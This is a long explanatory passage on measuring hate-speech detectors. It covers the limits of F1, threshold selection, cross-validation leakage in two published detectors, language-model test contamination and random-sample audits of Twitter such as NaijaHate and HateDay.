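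A macro average is better, but it still overstates how well a classifier detects hate speech. In the re-test by Alve and colleagues, macro F1 was 74.5% even though the F1 for hate speech was 44.2%, because the two easier classes raised the average.

### The algebra of F1

Even an F1 calculated for hate speech alone leaves out a good deal. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

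$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 score weights false positives and false negatives equally, so it doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes more often. For example, two detectors might each screen a set of posts that includes 1,000 hateful ones. The first has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, so it finds 600 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags about 67 others. The second has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, so it finds 900 and wrongly flags 600. Both have an F1 score of 0.72, but the second wrongly flags nine times as many posts.

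The F1 formula does not include true negatives, the harmless posts that a detector correctly leaves alone. The eager detector's F1 would be the same whether its 600 false flags came from 9,000 harmless posts or from 9 million. In the first case it wrongly flags one harmless post in 15, and in the second, one in 15,000. So nobody can predict from an F1 score alone how a detector would perform on a platform where hate speech is rarer. If the test had 9,000 harmless posts and 1% of posts on the platform are hate speech, the cautious detector's precision would fall to 45% and the eager one's to 12%. Their F1 scores, equal in the test, would be 0.51 and 0.21.

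F1 comes from information retrieval, where it makes sense to ignore true negatives. Someone searching a library does not care how many irrelevant books stayed on the shelves. In moderation, true negatives matter because each one is a harmless post whose author was not wrongly flagged.

### Why the best F1 needs a low threshold

Researchers also use F1 to choose thresholds. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

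F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged posts, divided by the number of hateful posts plus the number of flags. Flagging one more post, with a probability $s$ of being hateful, adds 1 to the denominator and on average $2s$ to the numerator. That raises F1 only if $2s$ is greater than the current F1. A classifier therefore maximizes F1 by flagging posts from the highest score to the lowest until $s$ falls to half of F1.

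If the best attainable F1 is 0.5, about what Davidson's model achieved on hate speech, the threshold that maximizes F1 is 0.25. Posts with a 25% chance of being hateful get flagged, and three out of four of them are harmless. The threshold can never be above 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1, and it falls as the classifier gets worse. Lipton and colleagues showed that when a classifier cannot tell hateful posts from harmless ones at all, flagging every post maximizes F1.

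The F1 formula gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but catching one more hateful post both removes a false negative and adds a true positive, which counts double, so a catch raises F1 more than a false flag lowers it. Someone who considered a miss three times as bad as a false flag would choose a threshold of 0.25. Researchers who maximize F1 adopt such a ratio without choosing it, and the ratio changes with the quality of their classifier.

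Alve and colleagues trained their model on Davidson's tweets once in the ordinary way and once with extra weight on the rarer classes. The extra weight raised the F1 for hate speech from 35.7% to 44.2%, which the researchers call the only large effect among the design choices they tested. It also raised the share of offensive tweets wrongly called hateful from 1.5% to 5.0%. On the scale of the full dataset, the reweighted model would find about 310 more hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 690 more that aren't hateful, so only 31% of the added flags would be correct. F1 still rose because added flags raise it whenever the share that are correct is more than half the current F1, which was 35.7%.

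Lipton and colleagues also point out that whether a post gets flagged depends on the other posts in its batch. A post with a 10% chance of being hateful will be flagged if it has the highest score in the batch. In a large batch where every other post has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is 0.33, so the same post is not flagged.

Macro F1 can make over-flagging worse, because it counts a rare class as much as a common one. Lipton and colleagues built a system to attach subject terms to biomedical articles, choosing from 26,853 terms, and set its thresholds to maximize macro F1. It assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The system had no useful evidence for those terms, so assigning them freely did little to lower its macro F1, and the respectable average hid the errors. A moderation system with separate labels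 for a dozen kinds of hate speech could over-flag the rarest kinds in the same way.

A threshold of 0.25 chosen on Davidson's sample would be even laxer on a live platform. At the prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, tweets scoring 0.25 would include about 63 harmless ones for each hateful one, instead of three, if they were otherwise like the tweets in the sample.

### The case for F1, and the alternatives

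F1 is still used for good reasons. Accuracy is a worse measure for rare classes. A program that flags nothing is 94% accurate on Davidson's tweets but has an F1 of zero on hate speech. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is also low when either precision or recall is low. A detector with perfect precision and 1% recall gets an F1 of 0.02, while an ordinary average would be about 0.5. Competitions also need a single number to pick a winner. Lipton and colleagues accept this, though they say that separate figures for precision and recall are more informative.

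The simplest alternative is therefore to print precision and recall for each class, preferably with the counts behind them. If a single number is necessary, F-beta lets researchers state which error they mind more:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

With $\beta = 2$ a miss weighs four times as much as a false flag, and with $\beta = 0.5$ a quarter as much. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested detectors on readers' comments in German online newspapers, used F2 because moderators there read every comment anyway, so they could tolerate false flags and mainly wanted few misses. (The formula printed in the paper has a 9 instead of a 5, which would inflate the scores if the calculations also used the 9.) On a platform that deletes flagged posts automatically, the same reasoning would favour F0.5.

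To guard against a one-sided preference for recall, *Digital Guardians* combined F2 with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes, including true negatives (TN):

$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for random guessing. The two imaginary detectors, tested on 1,000 hateful and 9,000 harmless posts, would score as follows:

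| | Cautious detector | Eager detector |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 67 | 600 |
| Missed hateful posts | 400 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| F0.5 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| F2 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The Matthews correlation hardly distinguishes between two classifiers whose precision and recall are swapped, even though it includes true negatives. When harmless posts vastly outnumber hateful ones, it approaches the square root of precision times recall, which treats precision and recall symmetrically, as F1 does. It helps identify programs that flag everything or nothing, but it provides little information about who bears the errors.

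Recall at a fixed precision is closer than F1 to what a platform needs to know. The tester decides what share of flags must be correct, say 90%, sets the threshold to match, and reports how much of the hate speech the detector still finds. The cautious detector would score 60%, but the eager one would need a higher threshold before anyone could compare them. Because precision depends on how common hate speech is, the tester has to fix precision at the platform's own prevalence, which requires either a random sample of its posts or the formula that links precision to prevalence.

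### What recent papers report

Reporting has improved since Zhang and Luo's complaint, though unevenly. Two surveys, *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) and *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), still find that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are the usual measures. But macro F1 is now a common main score. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) uses it because the largest class would dominate accuracy. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on telling reclaimed slurs from hateful ones. The competition ranked it by macro F1, and the paper also reports precision and recall for each class. The multilingual survey warns that macro averages can still obscure errors in smaller languages and in posts that mix languages, and it recommends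 reporting results per class and per language.

Some papers report several scores. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) gives precision, recall, accuracy, weighted F1 and macro F1, and explains that high precision matters "to avoid overcensorship". *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) includes both F0.5 and F2 and explains when each is suitable. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of Bangla, calculates both per-class and average scores, and adds a test set of informal posts from real platforms.

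No choice of average helps if the classes themselves have changed. Zia and Malik (2026), in *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, report an F1 of 96.78% on Davidson's tweets in a two-class test, for which they merged the hateful and offensive tweets into a single class called "hate". *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) did the same, whereas *HateCheck* merged the offensive tweets with the harmless ones. Merging the hateful and offensive tweets makes 83% of the dataset positive, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 91% on the merged class. A perfect detector of the merged class would flag 20,620 tweets, but Davidson's labellers judged only 1,430 of them to be hate speech. By their definition, 93% of the detector's flags would be false.

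In a second test, Zia and Malik kept the three original labels and reported an F1 of 97.00%. If that is a weighted average, their model could still have missed many hateful tweets. A model that labeled 650 of the 1,430 hateful tweets as offensive and made no other errors would also score 97%, but its F1 for hate speech would be only 71%.

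## How cross-validation overstated two leading detectors

A test score can mislead if the classifier has already learned something from the test posts. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, three computer scientists at the University of Chile, found that this had happened with two detectors that then had the best published results. They had only meant to check how well the detectors worked on other datasets, but when they read the code they noticed mistakes in both tests. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019) reports their findings, and they published an extended version in 2021.

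Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 93% for their detector in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar reported 94% for theirs in 2018. Both teams used a collection of tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. The Chilean researchers could still download 14,949 of its roughly 16,000 tweets, including 4,839 hateful ones. They ran each detector with its original code, then again with the mistake corrected. They then tested both detectors on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a competition on detecting hate speech against women and immigrants.

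| | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Published F1 | 93% | 94% |
| Original code, macro F1 | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Mistake corrected, macro F1 | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| SemEval tweets, macro F1 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| SemEval tweets, F1 for hate speech alone | 21.1% | 21.6% |

### Features learned from the test tweets

Badjatiya's detector is built in two stages. The researchers first train a neural network to predict the labels of tweets, and in doing so it learns a vector, a list of 200 numbers, for every word. They then keep only the vectors, average those of the words in each tweet, and train a set of decision trees to classify the averages.

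They properly cross-validated the second stage, a set of decision trees, but they had trained the first stage, a neural network, on the whole dataset, including the labels of the tweets they would later use for testing. For example, a misspelling might occur in only one tweet, which is labelled sexist. In a fair test, no part of the detector would have been trained on that word before classifying the tweet. Here the network has already moved the word's vector towards those of other words from sexist tweets, so the trees can classify the tweet correctly without having trained on it.

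Arango and colleagues repeated the test with vectors learned only from the training folds. Recall fell from 93.5% to 64.0% for racist tweets and from 87.5% to 47.8% for sexist ones. The false positive rate also rose, from 3.2% to 5.3%, but the leak had mainly hidden how much hate speech the detector missed. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) mention in their review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, that another group had tried and failed to reproduce the 93%. Arango and colleagues reproduced it by following the published code, including its mistake.

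### Hateful tweets copied before the split

Agrawal and Awekar put three copies of each hateful tweet into their dataset so that their network would give more weight to this minority class. This common technique, called oversampling, is harmless when applied only to the training tweets. But they made the copies before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets.

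When a dataset contains three copies of each hateful tweet and is split into ten folds, nearly every hateful tweet in the test fold has a copy in the training data. Each of its two copies has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the test fold too, so the chance that both are is 1 in 100. The other 99% of the time, at least one copy is in the training data. A program that only looked up each test tweet in the training data, labeling it hateful if it found a copy and harmless otherwise, would have 99% recall and, as long as no harmless tweet was duplicated, 100% precision.

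Arango and colleagues work through a similar example, with 15% of the data for testing, but they underestimate the problem. They calculate that a hateful tweet has a 38% chance of having copies on both sides of the split, and conclude that the lookup program's recall would be 38%. But nearly all the other hateful tweets have no copy in the test set, so they don't affect its recall. Of the hateful copies in the test set, $1 - 0.15^2$, or about 98%, have another copy in the training data.

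Copying the hateful tweets also inflated precision by making them a larger share of the test data. Three copies of 4,839 hateful tweets make 14,517, against 10,110 harmless ones, so the hateful share rose from 32% to 59%. That triples the ratio of correct flags to false ones, even for a detector that doesn't recognize copies of tweets it was trained on. In the corrected run, precision was 69.6% for racist tweets and 74.0% for sexist ones. If every wrong label were on a harmless tweet, tripling the ratio would raise these figures to 87% and 90%, most of the way to the 94.9% and 92.5% that the original code produced.

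Agrawal and Awekar reported that oversampling raised F1 from about 70% to over 90%. When the copies created by oversampling were confined to the training data, macro F1 was 79.6%, so perhaps half of that gain was real.

### Two people who wrote most of the hate speech

The data also had a flaw that correcting the code didn't fix. Eight people had written all the racist tweets in the collection, and one of them had written more than 90%. Another person had written over 40% of the sexist ones. Together these two accounted for 65% of the hateful tweets. When a random split puts some of a person's tweets in the training set and the rest in the test set, a classifier can score well by learning how that person writes or what they often write about.

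Arango and colleagues imagine a program that recognizes only these two people, labels everything by one of them racist and everything by the other sexist, and labels all other tweets harmless. They put its average F1 at 87%, though their figures give about 84% if the three classes count equally. Either score is higher than both detectors' corrected scores. The Antwerp detector could also have scored well by recognizing authors, because 66 people wrote most of the harmless tweets in its test.

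The researchers split the data so that no user's tweets were in both the training and test sets, and averaged the results of three such splits. Badjatiya's detector then found 15.4% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. Agrawal and Awekar's detector found 3.5% and wrongly flagged 2.0%, which is not much better than flagging tweets at random.

These results are poor partly because, in all three splits, one person wrote every racist tweet in the training data. The test is therefore little guide to how the same networks would perform if they were trained on tweets by a few hundred authors. It shows, however, that the corrected scores of 73% and 80% still depended heavily on authors the networks had seen in training.

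### What every fold has in common

If the code is correct and thousands of people wrote the tweets, cross-validation gives a good estimate of how a detector would perform on more tweets from the same collection. It still can't give the detector's precision on a platform, because each fold has roughly the collection's mix of tweets rather than the platform's.

About a third of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection are hateful. In the corrected runs, Badjatiya's detector wrongly labelled 5.3% of harmless tweets racist or sexist, while Agrawal and Awekar's detector wrongly labelled 13.5%. On a platform where 1% of posts are hateful, those rates would limit precision to 16% and 7%, even if the detectors caught every hateful post.

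Every fold also comes from the same keyword search. Waseem and Hovy collected tweets containing one of seventeen terms, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Hateful tweets without any of the terms are absent from every fold, so missing all such tweets would not lower a detector's test score. The everyday chatter that makes up most of Twitter is also absent, so the false positive rates on a platform may, as with the Antwerp detector, be lower than 5.3% and 13.5%.

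Some patterns in the dataset are accidental results of the search used to collect it. Yin and Zubiaga cite a study that found "football" and "announcer" among the words most strongly associated with hate speech in this dataset. A detector that learns this association scores better in every fold, but on a platform it would flag sports fans.

Random folds also mix old posts with new ones, so a detector may train on tweets written after the ones in its test. A deployed detector has to classify next month's posts, with slang and news events that nobody has labelled yet. *Hatevolution* (2025) warns that benchmarks fixed at one date can make language models look safer than they are.

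### Splitting by author, date or dataset

Splitting the data by author shows whether a detector recognizes hate speech from people whose posts weren't in its training data. This requires knowing who wrote each post, which many published datasets don't include. Davidson privately gave the Chilean researchers this information for the tweets in his dataset. The SemEval organizers declined to share theirs, citing privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users.

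Splitting the data by date means training a detector on older posts and testing it on newer ones, as a platform has to. Repeating the test on later and later months would show how quickly the detector's performance declines and how often it needs retraining. But if the same keyword search produced both the old and the new posts, the test still covers only posts with those keywords, and the proportion of hate speech among them depends on that search.

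Testing on another dataset changes the authors, keywords and period at once. Yin and Zubiaga's review of such tests found large drops in almost all of them. Two popular kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points of macro F1 when researchers trained them on one Twitter dataset and tested them on another. BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapted to the task, lost between 2 and 30 points. The smaller drops tended to occur between datasets built in similar ways, for example with similar search terms.

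Such a drop is hard to interpret because the definition of hate speech usually changes too. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines count a tweet as hateful if it uses a racist or sexist slur. SemEval's guidelines exclude merely offensive language and hatred of anyone other than women and immigrants. Yin and Zubiaga write that different labelling criteria result in "essentially different tasks". The fall to an F1 of 21% therefore reflects both real failures and differences in definition, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

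Nor does a second dataset supply a realistic prevalence. The SemEval set is 42% hateful.

### A better F1 with ten times the false flags

Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the training data. They kept at most 250 tweets per person in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. To bring in more authors, they added the 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson's collection. When no author appeared in both the training and test data, macro F1 on this new set was 78% for Badjatiya's detector and 76% for Agrawal and Awekar's, much higher than in the earlier split by author.

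They added none of Davidson's harmless tweets, so every tweet from that collection in the combined set is hateful. A program that could only tell the two collections apart would therefore find 49% of the hate speech with no false positives, for an F1 of 66%. The two detectors had F1 scores of 69% and 74% for hate speech. *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection* (Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand, 2025) warns that if merged datasets have different shares of abusive posts, a classifier may learn which dataset a post came from. Splitting the data by author does not prevent this.

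The SemEval tweets were a better test, since they came from neither collection. After training on the new set, the detectors' F1 for hate speech rose from 21% to 53% (Badjatiya) and from 22% to 62% (Agrawal and Awekar), and the paper presents this as a substantial improvement. The false positive rates, which follow from the recall it reports for harmless tweets, give a different impression:

| Detector and training data | Recall | False positive rate | F1 for hate speech | Precision at 1% prevalence |
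|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya, original set | 12.5% | 4.1% | 21% | 3.0% |
| Badjatiya, new set | 64.4% | 57.6% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Agrawal and Awekar, original set | 13.2% | 6.5% | 22% | 2.0% |
| Agrawal and Awekar, new set | 87.3% | 67.5% | 62% | 1.3% |

The retrained detectors flagged more than half of the harmless tweets, at least ten times as many as before. Flagging every SemEval tweet would have given an F1 of 59%, higher than one retrained detector's score and only three points below the other's. Part of the change may amount to a lower threshold, because the new training set was 42% hateful and the old one 32%. The published figures don't show whether the retrained detectors would also have found more hate speech at the old false positive rate. Arango and colleagues had good evidence that the choice of authors matters, but the original detectors, though poor, would have been much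 safer for innocent users.

### Test sets that language models have already read

Badjatiya's team and Agrawal and Awekar knew which posts their programs had learned from. Someone who builds a detector on a large language model usually doesn't, because the model's developer trained it on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test set. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe three ways this can happen. The developer may collect a published test set along with other web pages, collect the public material used to build the test set, or store and reuse the questions that researchers send to the model during a test. Of the main models from 30 developers, only nine came with open training data or adequate figures on the overlap between training and test data.

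*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which trains language models on many harmful-content datasets together, distinguishes between a model that has seen the text of a test post and one that has also seen its label. The paper considers exposure to the text "highly likely" for datasets from public social media such as Twitter, and exposure to the labels harder to assess. Exposure to the labels is more serious because it repeats the problem with Agrawal and Awekar's copied tweets. The risk may depend on how a dataset's makers released it. Waseem and Hovy published tweet IDs with labels, so a reader needed Twitter to get the text, while Davidson's public file has the text and the label side by side.

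It is difficult to tell from outside whether a finished model was trained on a particular text. A common method measures how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that it predicts familiar text better. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), such signals can be weak in modern models, and small changes of wording can alter the result. Hate-speech researchers often can't tell whether a model has already seen their datasets. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* tested three models on three datasets and could rule out prior exposure to those datasets only for Flan-T5. There was no clear information for Llama 3 and Mistral.

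Jaremko and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 and two other models on abuse that avoids slurs, considered leakage unlikely. They argued that a model that had seen the answers would have scored higher, and that their datasets were too small to be useful to developers for further training. The first argument counts against memorization of the full datasets, but a model might remember only some of the posts. The scores were also not low, since GPT-4, given ten examples, reached a macro F1 of 82.4% on the dataset about identity groups, compared with 81.8% for a single human labeller.

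Comparing how models perform on older and newer data gives stronger evidence, though it isn't specific to hate speech. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) found that GPT-3 and other models of the time did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones, after accounting for difficulty. Zhang and Klyman cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from a contest site and none of the recent ones.

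This also weakens the test on a second dataset. *xList-Hate* (2026) evaluates its detector on several public collections and keeps *HateCheck* for testing only. That is good practice, but for any detector built on a language model, it keeps the test data out of only the last round of training. The model may have been trained on all of the collections years earlier. New benchmarks can also contain older data. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) built a test of 7,704 examples to match Facebook's rules, and took 5,174 of them from one older public dataset.

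One remedy is to write new test cases, as Xiong (2026) did in *Which definition of hate speech* to check results for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy a released benchmark into other datasets and forums, from which it can enter the next model's training data. Keeping the test secret avoids this, but then everyone else has to trust whoever holds it. Either way, invented cases contain whatever share of hate speech their author chose. A random sample of posts made on a platform after the model's training ended would be unseen and contain a realistic share of hate speech. *HateDay* (2024), which tested detectors on random tweets, found that academic datasets had largely overestimated the detectors' performance.

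## Detectors tested on random samples of Twitter

Manuel Tonneau, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the World Bank, has led three studies that tested detectors on random samples of tweets. *NaijaHate* covers Nigeria, and *HateDay* covers tweets in eight languages from a single day. The third, a 2026 audit, drew larger samples from the same day as *HateDay* and put hate speech at 0.29% of tweets.

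### Thirty thousand Nigerian tweets

For *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), the researchers collected as much of Nigerian Twitter as they could find, 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million people. They downloaded the tweets of users who gave a location in Nigeria, then those of other Nigerian users whom those users had mentioned, and continued until no new users turned up. They set aside 100 million random tweets for training and another 100 million for testing, and labelled a random 30,000 for the main test. They hired four labellers, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, and three of them read each tweet.

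Only 49 of the 30,000 randomly sampled tweets (0.16%) were hateful. English hate-speech datasets are 31% hateful on average, so the random sample had about 280 times as many harmless tweets per hateful tweet as a typical dataset.

The researchers also tested their detectors on two richer sets. One came from the same pool as their training data, which they had gathered with keywords and with an early detector. The other consisted of tweets to which ten different detectors had given high scores. Average precision was as follows:

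| Detector | Held-out training pool (about 28% hateful) | High-scoring tweets (50% hateful) | Random tweets (0.16% hateful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| BERTweet | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| HateBERT | 67.8% | 78.6% | 7.6% |
| mDeBERTaV3 | 29.2% | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Perspective API | | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | | 60.3% | 3.1% |

The first four are language models that the team trained on 4,012 labelled Nigerian tweets. NaijaXLM-T had also been trained beforehand on the full 2.2 billion tweets. The team did not train GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, or the Perspective API on Nigerian data.

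mDeBERTaV3 evidently learned nothing, because its three scores are almost exactly the share of hateful tweets in each set, which is what random guessing would give. This puts the other numbers in proportion. A score of 60% on the high-scoring tweets is only ten points better than chance, while 34% on the random tweets is about 200 times chance. The best detectors were therefore good at ranking tweets, and still nowhere near good enough to act on their own. No threshold gave NaijaXLM-T both a precision and a recall above 50%.

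The test sets richer in hate speech ranked the detectors in roughly the right order but understated the gaps between them. HateBERT looks somewhat worse than BERTweet on the held-out tweets, but on random tweets its average precision is less than a quarter of BERTweet's.

The lower prevalence of hate speech in random samples can alone account for most of the drop in precision. According to Tonneau and colleagues, the 1% of random tweets with the highest scores included 60% of the hateful ones. About 29 of those 300 tweets were hateful, so precision was about 10%, even though the detector wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the harmless tweets. At the same error rates, precision would be 97% on a dataset that was 31% hateful.

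Some of the detectors were also trained on unsuitable data. One was trained on HateXplain, a dataset of posts in American English, and had an average precision of 84% on held-out posts from that dataset but 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. It gave very high scores to tweets with a Hausa phrase for "How are you", because one of the words is spelled like an English slur for Jews.

### One day of Twitter in eight languages

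In September 2022, researchers recorded all 375 million public tweets, including retweets, posted during a 24-hour period, about ten minutes after each one appeared. *HateDay*, which Tonneau and colleagues posted in November 2024 and revised in 2025, uses twelve random samples of 20,000 of these tweets. Eight samples each cover one language, and four each cover one country (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets, and on average they found 0.7% to be hateful.

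Public detectors had an average precision of 9.4% on these samples, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests, which are short sentences written to probe a detector.

The audit's estimate of 0.29% is lower than *HateDay*'s 0.7% at least partly because the audit counted only what Twitter's policy prohibited, and that policy didn't protect political groups. Both are within the range of published estimates for large platforms, 0.003% to 0.7%. The audit also found 51 hateful tweets among 30,000 from Nigeria, or 0.17%, almost the same as *NaijaHate*'s figure.

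Prevalence varies by language, but detectors did not do best where hate speech was most common. The table gives the audit's results for the best public detector in each language that produces a continuous score, which in all eight was Perspective:

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% | 51 |
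| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% | 87 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% | 32 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% | 49 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% | 57 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% | 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% | 197 |

Turkish has the second-highest prevalence of hate speech and by far the worst detection. Unclear labels probably don't explain this, since the Turkish labellers agreed with one another more than those for any other language. Portuguese has the lowest prevalence and a respectable detection score, but that score depends on 32 tweets. English, which has the most training data, ranks fifth in detection.

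### Insults, quotations and missing context

Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the tweets with the highest 0.5% of scores in each sample were offensive but not hateful. These tweets insulted someone or swore but didn't attack a protected group, so Twitter's policy allowed them. In a sample of 30,000, that is 57 of the top 150 tweets. In many samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in this top group. A stricter threshold prevents few of these errors because the offensive tweets already have some of the highest scores.

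Most of the other false flags in the top 0.5% were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech, or whose meaning depended on context or a small difference in spelling. A reply such as "send them all back" could be about refugees or faulty shoes. The labellers had only the text of each tweet, so some of these cases were hard for them to classify too.

Even a search for the most explicit phrases can pick up tweets that only quote them. To check whether Twitter was deleting obvious violations within minutes, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine seemingly unambiguous calls to kill or exterminate a group, such as "gas the jews". One of the researchers read the 90 tweets this returned and found that only 5 were real calls for violence. The other 85 presumably quoted, reported or condemned the words.

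Offensive tweets do so much damage to precision because there are so many of them. Let $k$ be the number of offensive tweets for each hateful one, and $m$ the number of neutral tweets. If a detector flags a share $r$ of the hateful tweets, $o$ of the offensive ones and $n$ of the neutral ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + k\,o + m\,n}$$

In the part of the *NaijaHate* training data collected with keywords, 33% of tweets were hateful and 17% offensive, so $k$, the ratio of offensive to hateful tweets, was about 0.5. In the random sample, 1.6% were offensive, and $k$ was about 10. A detector that flags 60% of hateful tweets, 20% of offensive ones and no neutral ones would have a precision of 85% on the keyword tweets and 23% on the random ones. To reach 50% precision on the random tweets while still flagging 60% of the hateful ones, it could flag only 6% of the offensive ones.

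Neutral tweets also affect precision, because the random sample had about 600 of them for each hateful one. If the same detector flagged one neutral tweet in a thousand, it would add as many false flags as it had correct ones, and precision would fall to 19%. Davidson's dataset had a realistic ratio of offensive to hateful tweets, about 13 to 1, so training on it could teach a detector to tell hatred from swearing. But it had only 3 neutral tweets per hateful one, so testing on it would reveal little about errors on ordinary conversation.

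### Sending the highest scores to moderators

If detectors rank well but classify badly, a platform can use them to decide what its moderators read first. In most of the *HateDay* samples, reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate speech. Catching more than 80% would take a review of at least 10% of all tweets. The table applies these results, and those from Nigeria, to 100,000 tweets:

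| | Hateful tweets present | Tweets reviewed | Hateful tweets found | Share of the pile that is hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HateDay*, top 1% | 700 | 1,000 | 140–280 | 14–28% |
| *HateDay*, top 10% | 700 | 10,000 | 560 | 6% |
| *NaijaHate*, top 1% | 163 | 1,000 | 98 | 10% |
| *NaijaHate*, top 10% | 163 | 10,000 | 124 | 1.2% |

The *HateDay* rows assume the average prevalence of 0.7%. In a language with less hate speech, the tweets sent for review would contain less of it. If the platform automatically deleted the top 1% of tweets instead of reviewing them, 72% to 86% of the deleted tweets would break no rule.

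The share of tweets that are hateful falls further down the list. In the *HateDay* samples, the 9,000 tweets added by going from 1% to 10% would include 280 to 420 hateful ones, or 3 to 5%, which is still several times the rate among randomly chosen tweets. In Nigeria, the added 9,000 would include 26. Nigeria has about 920,000 tweets a day, so reviewing 1% means reading 9,200, which a small team can manage. Raising that to 10% means reading 92,000 to find about 240 more hateful tweets.

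Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 audit estimates the cost of getting 80% of hateful tweets to a moderator across the eight languages. If three moderators read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour, this would take about 26,700 moderators on duty each day and 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one moderator per tweet, the cost drops to 5.5% of revenue. In the share of their time that went to hate speech, Twitter's reported staff could have covered between roughly 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German.

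Platforms can save money by prioritizing tweets that people see. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% of the hateful tweets attracted 80% of the engagement. When the researchers ranked tweets by hate score and engagement together, preventing 80% of the engagement with hate speech cost 7.9% of revenue. These estimates are rough. An earlier version of the paper put the cost of this option at 2.9% of revenue and the cost of reviewing 80% of hateful tweets at 60.6%.

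The simulation assumes that moderators recognize hate speech and never remove a harmless tweet. But a moderator who read the *HateDay* pile of 10,000 tweets, 560 of them hateful, and wrongly removed 5% of the harmless ones would make 472 wrongful removals, nearly as many as the correct ones. A majority vote of three such moderators would reduce the wrongful removals to about 70 if their mistakes were independent, but people often misjudge the same borderline tweets.

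Twitter itself caught much less hate speech. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the audit's language samples, 144 had disappeared five months later, and that number includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Twitter's recall was therefore at most 20%. After the researchers accounted for other differences between tweets, hateful ones were no more likely to disappear than harmless ones.

### Small samples and public detectors

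Each *HateDay* sample of 20,000 random tweets contained only 31 to 430 hateful ones, so estimates of recall are imprecise. If a detector catches 12 out of 31, its measured recall is 39%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 56%. The 60% recall in Nigeria, based on 49 hateful tweets, has an interval of 45% to 72%. Sampling error may explain small differences between languages or detectors, but the gap between 34% and 83% average precision is far too large for that.

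*HateDay* and the audit also cover only a single day on one platform, which changed owners a month later. An election or a war could alter the amount of hate speech and the kind of harmless talk that resembles it. *NaijaHate* covers sixteen years, but it includes only tweets that were still online when they were collected, so it may be missing some of the worst.

A more serious objection is that these were public detectors, selected in August 2024 largely by number of downloads. A platform can train its own detector on its moderators' decisions. It also knows who has reported a post, what the post was replying to and how the author has behaved before, none of which these detectors used. Its detector should therefore do better. *NaijaHate* suggests how much local training can help, since average precision rose from 4.3% with Perspective to 34% with the best detectors trained on Nigerian tweets.

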